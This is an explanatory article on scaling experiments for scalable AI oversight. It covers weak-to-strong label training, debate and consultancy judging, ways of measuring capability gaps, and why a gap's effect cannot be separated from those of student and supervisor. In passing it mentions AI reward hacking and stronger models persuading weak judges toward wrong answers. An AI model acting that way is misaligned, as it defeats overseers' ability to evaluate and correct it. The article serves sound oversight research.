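# Student size, supervisor size, capability gap and model family in scaling checks of AI oversight

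## What a scaling check can change: the student, the supervisor, the gap or the model family

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it, usually during training. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more frequent. RLHF depends on raters being able to tell good responses from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker supervisor judge or train a more capable system.

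A method that works on the models a research team has may not work when the system is more capable than the people supervising it. The team cannot test this directly, because it often has no answer key for tasks its members cannot evaluate. Researchers therefore use an analogy in which a weak model stands in for the human, a stronger model stands in for the superhuman system, and the tasks have known answers. A scaling check repeats the experiment with other models to see whether the result holds.

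The conclusions a scaling check can support depend on what the experimenters change between runs. They can change the student (the model under supervision) or the supervisor (the model or person that labels, judges or rewards the student's work). They can also change the capability gap between the two, or the model family that either one comes from.

### Training a student on a supervisor's labels

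Most of the experiments use one of two settings. In the labelling setting, a student learns a task from labels that a weaker supervisor produced. Burns and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Make the weak supervisor. The experimenters take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on one particular task, using correct labels. The small model then labels a fresh set of examples, and it gets some of them wrong.
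2. Train the student. A larger pretrained model trains on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train the ceiling. A second copy of the larger model trains on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, estimates how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

All three models then take the same test, which the experimenters grade against correct answers. EleutherAI, an open research group that repeated the procedure on publicly available models, splits its data into four parts: one to train the supervisor, one for the supervisor to label, one for deciding when to stop the student's training, and one for the final test. The third part also uses the supervisor's labels, which preserves the analogy to a team overseeing a superhuman system, since that team would have no correct labels to consult at that point either.

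Burns and colleagues had reason to hope that a student could do better than copy its weaker supervisor. A large pretrained model has already learned much of what it needs for many tasks, so the labels may only have to draw that ability out. Across most of the model sizes they tried, students trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperformed that supervisor, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.

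The usual measure of the effect is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from the supervisor's score to the strong ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the trained student 75%, the student has covered 15 of the 30 points, and PGR is 0.50. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would score 60% and have a PGR of 0. A student that reached 90% would have a PGR of 1, and a student that scored below its supervisor would have a negative PGR. The denominator differs from pair to pair, so pairs with the same PGR can have different gains.

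The labelling setting works with any pair of models and needs no human participants, so it is easy to repeat. Published studies have chosen quite different pairs. Burns and colleagues used a series of OpenAI models that share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the student was Qwen 3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat, an Alibaba model from an earlier generation. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) extends the setting to reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them, and keeps the same trio of supervisor, student and ceiling.

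### Judging answers in debate and consultancy

In the judging setting, the supervisor is a judge that rules on answers stronger models have argued for. The student is the model whose answers or arguments the judge evaluates.

Debate is the best-known form. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit, after which a human judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. The idea is that a judge who would never find a flaw alone may recognize it once the opposing agent points it out.

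Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, turned this into a procedure that later studies copied with small changes. Each question has one correct and one wrong answer, and the experimenters assign each answer to one of two copies of the same model. In each of three rounds, the copies write arguments of at most 150 words at the same time, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Because model judges tend to favour one position on the page, the experimenters show each transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. Judge accuracy is the share of rulings that name the correct answer.

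Consultancy is the standard comparison for debate. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions it over the same number of rounds as in a debate before ruling. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, consultants have 300 words per argument, so that both procedures give the judge up to 900 words in all. The baseline goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time. Khan and colleagues run every question twice, with the consultant defending the correct answer once and the wrong answer once, so a judge that believed every consultant would be right exactly 50% of the time.

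In the Google DeepMind study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the feedback cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that this probably makes it a weak baseline, so they add open versions. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen. In open debate, one debater does the same and the other has to take the opposite side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) go further by having one model write its own solution and letting a critic agree or disagree with it. A useful experiment also records how well the judge does without help, because a protocol adds nothing if the judge does no better with it than alone.

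In all these studies the models only follow prompts. Debate can also supply the reward during training, as its inventors intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to write mathematical solutions and to criticize them. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges each solution eight times. If six of the eight judgments favour the solution, its writer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The judge is not trained, so any change in the outcome comes from the student.

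Studies in the judging setting differ in how they make the supervisor weaker. Khan and colleagues ask questions about a long story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Kenton and colleagues (2024) object that superhuman systems will probably surpass people in reasoning, knowledge and much else, as well as access to a text. Most of their tasks hide nothing from the judge and instead use a weaker model as the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hide nothing and choose debaters that rank above the judges on public leaderboards. A hidden story gives the student an advantage, but it is hard to say how large. The capability gap is instead the student's capability minus the supervisor's in some stated unit, and without a unit nobody can say whether one experiment had a wider gap than another.

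### One pair of models, altered four ways

Elasky and colleagues first measured how many of 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ each of their models solved alone. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65.2% and the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 52.0%. If the larger model is the student and the smaller one is the supervisor, the capability gap, measured by solve rate, is 13.2 percentage points. The table shows how each kind of change affects this example pair.

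| What changes | Student (solve rate) | Supervisor (solve rate) | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 13.2 points |
| The student | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 21.7 points |
| The supervisor | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 0 points |
| The gap, by moving both models | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 8.5 points |
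| The student's family | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 15.7 points |

Elasky and colleagues ran the starting pair and the pair of Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B. The other combinations are only illustrations.

Changing the student or the supervisor also changes the gap, which is the difference in capability between them. If the new supervisor is a copy of the student, there is no gap. Some studies include this condition as the end point of a series of increasingly strong supervisors.

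When both models move up, the gap narrows and the level, meaning the pair's overall capability, rises. Two pairs can have the same gap but different levels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B solved 67.7% and 59.0% of the same problems, a gap of 8.7 points. The gap between the two larger Qwen models is almost the same, but both gpt-oss models scored about six points lower than their Qwen counterparts.

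A model family is a set of models, usually of different sizes, that share a developer, architecture and pretraining data. (Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are successive generations, so treating them as one family is a simplification.) Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with gpt-oss-120B changes the developer and the training data but raises the student's solve rate by only 2.5 points. If the experiment's outcome then changed a lot, the difference in capability would probably not be the reason. However, the solve rates come from one coding test, and the two models could be far apart on another task.

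### Sweeps, grids and swaps

A student sweep keeps the supervisor fixed and varies the student, for instance with Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3.5-35B and then Qwen3.5-122B. A supervisor sweep keeps the student fixed and varies the supervisor. A grid pairs every supervisor with every student, so three supervisors and four students make twelve experiments. A family swap replaces one model in a pair with a model from another family, ideally one of equal capability, and keeps the other fixed.

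The labels on published studies do not always make the design clear. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues uses two designs. In its main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 does all the arguing and the judge is Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 or Gemini Pro 1.5, which makes a supervisor sweep. In a separate experiment, the same four models take turns as debaters before a fixed judge, which makes a student sweep. The supervisor sweep also changes family, since GPT-3.5 comes from OpenAI and the other judges from Google. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also varied the judge and kept the same consultants. Burns and colleagues used a grid, with supervisors and students of many sizes from a single series. The two models in EleutherAI's pair come from different families, but the post reports no matching pair from within one family for comparison, so this is not a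 family swap.

### Where human supervisors fit

The distinction between these designs matters because the main case of interest is human oversight, where people's judgment stays roughly fixed while the systems they supervise improve from one generation to the next. Of the four designs, the student sweep copies this arrangement most directly. A supervisor sweep measures how much a better judge helps, which is useful to a laboratory choosing among judge models but much less useful to one whose judges are people.

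Kenton and colleagues (2026) suggest that having each generation of models judge the next is a more realistic path than relying on human judges. The supervisor would then improve along with the student, so the gap between them might stay about the same while both became more capable. A sweep that varies only the student's size would not represent this case. A grid of student and supervisor sizes includes such pairs if it covers enough sizes.

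Either view leaves the question of family open, because humans don't belong to any model family. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results could look better than those of humans supervising future systems. A future system will have learned from human text to predict what people think and say, so it may copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than a present-day student copies a small model's. Present-day students have also seen human-level answers to many of the test tasks during pretraining, and those abilities may be easier to draw out than ones that don't appear in any human text. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar worry about their 2026 experiment. Its judge and student have similar architectures and training data, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman system might fail in qualitatively different ways. Such differences may show up in biases of judgment. *AI Safety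 via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that some biases found in language models resemble human ones and others do not.

Swapping one company's model for another's cannot settle whether results with model supervisors also hold for human ones, because both companies' models are trained largely on text that people wrote. The direct test is to use human supervisors. Burns and colleagues proposed having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest available models, to see whether the results resemble those with model supervisors. Carro and colleagues ran a version of this comparison in the judging setting, where Claude Opus 4.5 did all the arguing and the judges were eight weaker language models and, in separate experiments, 507 people without expertise in the topics.

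## Parameter count, training compute and measured capability

Researchers who run scaling checks usually describe their models by size. EleutherAI's student, for example, had sixteen times as many parameters as its supervisor. That ratio may not match the capability gap. Parameters and capability rise together within some series of models, but they can diverge, as can the other common measures: training compute, score on the task itself, chat-arena Elo and composite indices.

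### Parameter count

Parameter count ranks models well by capability when one developer trained them all in the same way on the same data, but it is a much weaker guide across developers. On the coding problems of Elasky and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B's solve rate was only 2.5 points higher than Qwen3.5-35B's, although it has more than three times as many parameters, judging by the model names.

Some models also have two parameter counts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, as Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) explains. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used in a single step. Mistral gives both for its largest model, Mistral Large 4. Its preview documentation in early October 2026 listed 1.05 trillion parameters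 in total and 49 billion active. The current model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), keeps the total but puts the active count at 52 billion, about 5% of the total. The model uses four of its 128 experts at each step, along with one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

A model's total parameter count largely determines how much memory it needs, and its active count largely determines how much arithmetic it does for each token (a word or part of a word). Neither measures capability, and the choice between them can change the shape of a scaling curve. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes three dense models, whose parameters are all active, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also describes Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active. Mistral Large 3 is 48 times the size of the 14-billion model by total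 count and three times its size by active count. If experimenters used each model in the series as the student, the top of the curve would show a long flat stretch when plotted against total count and a steep rise when plotted against active count.

Developers do not publish parameter counts for many frontier models, so outsiders have to guess. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, notes that OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $15 for GPT-4o, and infers that the price probably reflects the model's size. That is plausible for two models from one company at about the same time, but price is not a reliable guide to size in general because sellers set prices for many reasons. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, and if price were proportional to size, GPT-4o would have more than seven trillion parameters, which is implausible.

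A product name may refer to more than one model. *Notes and updates on GPT 5*, a forum post, describes GPT-5 as a family of models plus a router that chooses among them for each prompt, so an oversight study that lists "GPT-5" as its judge does not specify a single model size.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most of it has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Researchers can sometimes estimate compute even when a model's parameter count is secret, and compute is useful for comparing models within a single series. For example, Burns and colleagues gave the sizes of their OpenAI models as fractions of GPT-4's compute.

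Meta's Llama 3 series is a favorable case for comparing models by pretraining compute. Within eight months, Meta released eight text-only models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Because the period was so short, tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* assumes that training methods improved little and fits a curve of the models' benchmark performance against pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, performed about as well as this curve predicts or better.

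Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of post-training now buys what $200 million plus $2 million bought before. Epoch AI acknowledges that the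 tenfold figure is rough because the data were limited and the effect varies by benchmark.

Training compute can also be a poor guide to capability when two models have the same kind of training but different makers. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is one analyst's belief about OpenAI's view, but it is compatible with the Llama-based curve, because a model can be on trend across a set of benchmarks and still do worse than expected on one task.

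Compute comparisons depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. If it included earlier experiments, GPT-5 would probably have used more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also asks whether the total for a small model that learned from a larger model's output should include the compute used to train the larger model. Architecture matters too. A commenter on *How to update if pre training is dead*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the mixture-of-experts models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 had 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The commenter then adjusts the ratio to between 70 and 140, because sparse models get more out of each operation and these two may have trained for longer than was efficient. These are an outsider's guesses, but comparisons of raw compute across architectures need some correction of this kind.

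### Scores, ratings and indices

The score on the task itself is the most direct unit for a scaling check. If the student's job is to solve programming problems, the share that the student and supervisor each solve alone indicates how much better the student is. Task scores are informative only in the middle of their range, because when both models score near the top or bottom, a large difference in ability may appear as only a point or two.

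The capability gap between two models also depends on the task, and can even change sign. When Mistral released the preview of Large 4, Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported early results that put Large 4 behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. On a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Large 4 scored three times as high as GPT-6 Astra. An experimenter could therefore use either model as the weak supervisor and the other as the strong student, depending on whether the task was code or law.

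Chat-arena Elo gives models a common rating without any answer key. Users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rating system turns the votes into numbers such that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model would beat the other:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points in arena Elo predicts a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only for models that competed in the same pool. The ratings are good at ranking models by how much people like their answers to everyday questions. They are less reliable on hard questions, because a voter who cannot tell whether a proof is correct will vote on something else, such as how clear or confident it looks. Some studies of oversight games also use Elo, but they compute it from wins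 in the game itself, so their ratings can't be compared with arena ratings.

Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so it can place models on one scale even when they took different tests. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, is another example. Such indices are good for ordering models by general level across developers and over several years, but they hide the differences between tasks that a scaling check depends on. According to Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, Large 4 ranks only fifth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, and that rank does not predict the legal result. Carro and colleagues picked debaters that ranked above their judges on public leaderboards. They could be fairly confident that the debaters were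 stronger in general, but the leaderboards did not measure how much stronger they were on the questions under debate.

### Changing capability without changing parameter count

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, held the student's parameter count fixed and varied the amount of pretraining. They wanted to know whether a student can surpass its weak supervisor without pretraining, and when during pretraining the ability appears.

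Yao and colleagues' theory treats learning a task as finding a direction. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the correct label depends only on how far the input extends along a hidden direction, v*. The supervisor labels the inputs using a different direction that is partly aligned with v*. The student starts with its own direction and adjusts it, one example at a time, to fit the supervisor's labels. The theory represents pretraining as a search for the direction along which the unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close to v*, pretraining gives the student a good starting point.

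A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to v*. Adapting an earlier theorem, the paper shows that for a class of hard tasks such a student learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, when the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. A student with enough pretraining starts inside a region around v* where each step tends to pull it closer. Let τ be the agreement with v* at the edge of this region, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. After T steps, the student's expected squared distance from v* is at most

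c(2 − 2τ) + (1 − c)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where c = (1 − δμ/d)^T,

plus a remainder that vanishes as d grows. The factor c begins at 1 and shrinks as training continues, so the bound moves from the first term, the distance at the edge of the region, toward the second, which acts as a floor. The floor rises with the bias in the supervisor's labels (φ) and with the step size (δ) and the size of the random fluctuations (G). It falls with the strength of the pull toward v* (μ). The student therefore improves for a while and then stalls, partly because of the supervisor's mistakes.

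The theorem does not compare the student with its supervisor. The student beats its supervisor only if it ends up closer to v*. In simulations with a supervisor whose agreement with v* was 0.5, a student that started at 0.1 never beat it, while students that started at 0.7 or above soon did. With much longer training, the successful students drifted back toward the supervisor's level. In simulation, the region extended to about 50 degrees from v*, while the proofs guaranteed only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees.

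The main experiment by Yao and colleagues used real language models. The students were 154 published checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, which are copies of each model saved at intervals during pretraining. The supervisors had about one billion parameters and came from the same two families. The task was to predict which of two responses people would prefer, with one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for the test. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

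The student sweep varies capability while keeping parameter count constant within each series. Training compute grows from one checkpoint to the next, so the study separates capability from parameter count but not from compute.

In both families, the earliest checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. Accuracy then rose and levelled off, with fluctuations. The abstract calls this a phase transition, which suggests a sudden change, but the results section describes accuracy as improving progressively. How abrupt the rise looks also depends on whether accuracy is plotted against checkpoint number or training step. Pythia-6.9B failed at roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints in the first 512 training steps and one every thousand steps after that, so the fifteenth falls at step 4,000 of 143,000, less than 3% of the way through training. The evidence for an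 early rise followed by a plateau is good, but the evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker.

The capability gap may also explain the early failures. The student had about seven times as many parameters as its supervisor at every checkpoint, but a model that has barely begun pretraining is presumably weaker than a one-billion-parameter model that has finished it. The gap would then have started below zero and increased during pretraining, so the first pairs would not have been weak-to-strong.

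Yao and colleagues tested two possible ways to predict which checkpoints would succeed. The first was the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the model's internal activations. The second was evaluation loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The table gives the share of variation in the students' accuracy that each explains (R²).

| Student and dataset | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
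|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-6.9B, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo-7B, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-7B, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe did better than the loss in three of the four cases and tied in the other. This is some support for measuring capability on the task itself, since the probe tests that task and the loss tests text prediction in general. The support is weaker than it looks, because the paper's main text describes the students as frozen models with a trainable linear layer on top. If they were trained that way, each student was itself a kind of linear probe with noisier labels, so it is unsurprising that the probe closely matched the students.

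Yao and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization applies to language models. Their paper discusses theoretical work in which the effect appears without pretraining, for example in networks with random features. Their language model experiments cover only two preference datasets, and they leave mathematical reasoning and code to future work.

### Post-training and reasoning effort

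A model's capability keeps changing after pretraining ends. Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the October preview and the release of the weights. According to Lautier, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks with terminal commands, rose from 28% to 41%. The total parameter count did not change, and the published active parameter count rose by 6%, which is too little to explain much of the 13-point gain.

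Users can also change the score without any training. Many current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) advertises this feature as a way for one model to replace separate fast and reasoning models. A table in RGB.ir's *Mistral Large 3*, a page from a model directory, lists Large 4 with a Terminal-Bench score of 42% at high effort and 26% at medium effort. This 16-point difference is larger than the gain from the three weeks of training. A paper that names its student only as "Mistral Large 4", without a version or effort setting, leaves much of the student's capability unspecified.

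### How to state a gap

A usable statement of a capability gap names its unit precisely. With parameters, that means saying whether the count is total or active, and with compute, whether it includes post-training. It also gives both models' scores on the experiment's own task, at the version and effort setting the experiment used. In the labelling setting researchers already have these numbers, since PGR requires the supervisor's score and the strong ceiling. In the judging setting they need a separate test of each model working alone, which Elasky and colleagues ran. Three of their pairs show what a size ratio would have missed:

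| Student and supervisor | Ratio of parameters, by name | Solve rates | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 65.2% and 52.0% | 13.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 6.0 | 67.7% and 59.0% | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 3.5 | 73.7% and 65.2% | 8.5 points |

The last two pairs have almost the same gap in solve rate, but one has a far larger parameter ratio. Reporting both scores along with the gap shows how well each model performs, which the gap alone does not.

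Gaps in different units, such as a sixteenfold difference in parameters, 13 points on a coding test and 100 points of Elo, cannot be ranked against each other without converting one unit into another. Conversion requires a set of models measured in both units, such as the eight Llama 3 models that tmychow used to relate compute to benchmark scores, and it is reliable only for models with similar training.

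## Why the gap cannot be changed on its own

Let S be the student's capability and W the supervisor's, both in the same unit. The capability gap G is then

G = S − W

No experiment can change the gap without changing the student or the supervisor, so it is hard to tell whether the gap itself has any effect. The same is true of a gap stated as a ratio, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms.

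### Three possible causes and two measurable slopes

Suppose that the outcome Y is a judge's accuracy, and that each quantity affects it in a straight line:

Y = constant + aS + bW + cG

Here a is the effect of the student's capability in itself, b is the effect of the supervisor's, and c is the effect of the gap. Substituting S − W for G gives

Y = constant + (a + c)S + (b − c)W

Data can determine a + c, the change in accuracy when only the student improves, and b − c, the change when only the supervisor improves. But no amount of data can determine a, b and c individually.

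For example, one researcher may believe that only the gap matters and that each extra point of gap lowers accuracy by one point (a = 0, b = 0, c = −1). Another may believe that the gap has no effect of its own, and that stronger students are harder to judge while stronger supervisors judge better (a = −1, b = 1, c = 0). In both cases a + c is −1 and b − c is 1, so the two researchers predict the same accuracy for every pair of models. In general, adding any number to a and subtracting it from both b and c leaves every prediction unchanged.

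Demographers have had this problem for decades. A person's birth year is the calendar year minus the person's age, so a statistical model cannot give separate slopes to age, calendar year (the period) and birth year (the cohort). *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) describes this as a problem that even an infinite sample would not solve. In AI oversight, the student corresponds to the period, the supervisor to age, and the gap to the cohort. Unlike demographers, who cannot choose when people are born, AI researchers can choose which models to pair, but the problem remains because G = S − W holds for every possible pair.

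A common workaround is to drop one of the three variables. As Fosse and Winship point out, this amounts to a strong assumption about that variable. Statistical models with different assumptions of this kind can fit the data equally well, so a good fit is no evidence for the assumption. Another workaround is to use a stand-in for one of the variables. For example, an oversight researcher could measure the student and supervisor in parameters and the gap in task scores, so that the three numbers no longer add up exactly. A regression would then return three separate slopes, but they would depend on where parameters and scores happen not to match.

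Fosse and Winship recommend setting bounds instead. Suppose that making the student more capable never by itself makes oversight worse (a ≥ 0), and the same is true of the supervisor (b ≥ 0). Then c can be no higher than a + c and no lower than −(b − c). For the two researchers above, both bounds are −1, so under these assumptions the one who blames the gap would be right. The other would reject a ≥ 0, arguing that more capable students may be more persuasive whoever the judge is. Data on judge accuracy cannot resolve that disagreement, but evidence about how the students' arguments change might.

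Two practical questions can be answered without knowing c by itself. If people supervise systems that keep improving, the relevant number is a + c. If each generation of models supervises the next and the gap stays constant, the relevant number is a + b, the sum of the two measurable slopes.

### A three-by-three grid

The numbers in the grid below are invented. Three supervisors can solve 50%, 60% and 70% of a set of problems alone, and three students can solve 70%, 80% and 90%. Each cell gives the judge's accuracy, with the capability gap in parentheses.

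| | Student 70% | Student 80% | Student 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 50% | 70% (gap 20) | 68% (gap 30) | 66% (gap 40) |
| Supervisor 60% | 75% (gap 10) | 73% (gap 20) | 71% (gap 30) |
| Supervisor 70% | 80% (gap 0) | 78% (gap 10) | 76% (gap 20) |

Each row is a student sweep, in which every ten points of student capability widen the gap by ten points and lower accuracy by 2 points. Each column is a supervisor sweep, in which every ten points of supervisor capability narrow the gap by ten points and raise accuracy by 5 points. Along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, both models improve equally, so the gap stays at 20 points while accuracy rises from 70% to 73% to 76%. Along the diagonal from top right to bottom left, the gap shrinks from 40 to 20 to 0 points while the pair's average capability stays at 70%. Accuracy rises from 66% to 73% to 80%, or 3.5 points for every ten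 points the gap narrows.

Widening the gap by ten points therefore lowers accuracy by 2, 5 or 3.5 points, depending on whether the researcher holds the supervisor, the student or their average constant. All three figures are correct. A claim about the effect of the gap "at a constant level" is incomplete without a definition of "level".

At least three explanations reproduce all nine cells exactly. The table gives the effect on accuracy, in points, of ten points of each quantity.

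| Explanation | Student's capability (a) | Supervisor's capability (b) | Gap (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap has no effect of its own | −2 | +5 | 0 |
| The student's capability has no effect of its own | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| The supervisor's capability has no effect of its own | +3 | 0 | −5 |

If neither model's capability does harm in itself, the effect of the gap lies somewhere between −5 and −2.

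The grid does rule out the claim that only the gap matters. If a and b were both zero, the three pairs with a gap of 20 would have the same accuracy, but they differ by up to 6 points. Anyone who pools all pairs and plots accuracy against the gap alone assumes there are no such differences. A simple way to test that assumption is to compare pairs with the same gap but different levels, which requires a grid or at least a few well-chosen pairs rather than a single row or column.

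Cancer researchers read their data in much the same way. In *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research*, Rosenberg and Miranda-Filho (2024) describe the Lexis diagram, a grid of age group against calendar period whose diagonals follow people born at the same time. They report the sum of the period and cohort slopes, called the Net Drift, because they can estimate the sum but not the two slopes separately. In the oversight grid, the Net Drift corresponds to a + c, the slope of a student sweep.

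### Curves and interactions

Researchers can learn more about the gap if its effect is not a straight line. Suppose that a judge is right 75% of the time whenever the gap is 20 points or less, and loses 8 points of accuracy for each further ten points of gap. The same nine pairs then give this grid:

| | Student 70% | Student 80% | Student 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 50% | 75% | 67% | 59% |
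| Supervisor 60% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Supervisor 70% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Improving the student from 70% to 90% lowers accuracy by 16 points under the weakest supervisor but not at all under the strongest. If the effects of the student and the supervisor added together, the improvement would lower accuracy by the same amount under every supervisor. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, as it does here.

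The algebra for a smooth curve is short. If the gap's effect includes a term −kG², then substituting S − W for G gives

−kG² = −kS² + 2kSW − kW²

and the middle term is an interaction between student and supervisor. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) makes the same substitution for birth cohorts, where a curved cohort effect turns into an interaction between age and period. The paper also argues that the standard model is wrong to assume three independent effects that add up. That objection applies to oversight too, since an interaction can have causes other than the gap. For instance, a judge above a certain skill might catch every false argument, however capable the student that wrote it. If the gap were the cause, the curve should bend at the same gap in every row that is long enough to include the bend. If the judge's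 skill were the cause, the pattern should change at a particular supervisor.

Even a clear bend leaves part of the gap's effect unknown. In the second grid, the line becomes steeper by 8 points per ten points of gap once the gap passes 20. The data establish that change in slope, but not that the slope was zero before the bend, because tilting the whole line and adjusting the student and supervisor effects to match gives the same nine numbers. The bend also depends on how capability is measured, because a relationship that is straight in one measure may curve in another.

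### How PGR hides changes in accuracy

Performance gap recovered (PGR) adds another difficulty because its denominator is itself a capability gap, measured in task score. A researcher who plots PGR against the gap is therefore plotting a ratio against its own denominator.

The first row of the table below is the earlier example of PGR, and the other two rows change one model each.

| Pair | Supervisor | Trained student | Strong ceiling | Gain over supervisor | PGR | Change in PGR per point of error in the student's score |
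|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 60% | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Bigger student | 60% | 77% | 95% | 17 points | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Better supervisor | 80% | 85% | 90% | 5 points | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The bigger student is more accurate than the original one and improves more on its supervisor, but its PGR is slightly lower because its ceiling rose by 5 points and its own score by only 2. PGR is a reasonable measure of how much of the student's ability the weak labels bring out, but a lower PGR doesn't mean that a bigger student is less accurate.

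With the better supervisor, PGR stays at 0.50 although the gain falls from 15 points to 5, and the measurement becomes less reliable. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the student's score is about 1.1 points for this pair, where the score is near 85%, and about 1.4 points for the original pair. A change of one standard error in that score moves PGR by 0.11 for this pair and by 0.05 for the original. The pair with the better supervisor would need a test of roughly 6,000 questions to match the original pair's precision, even if the other two scores had no error.

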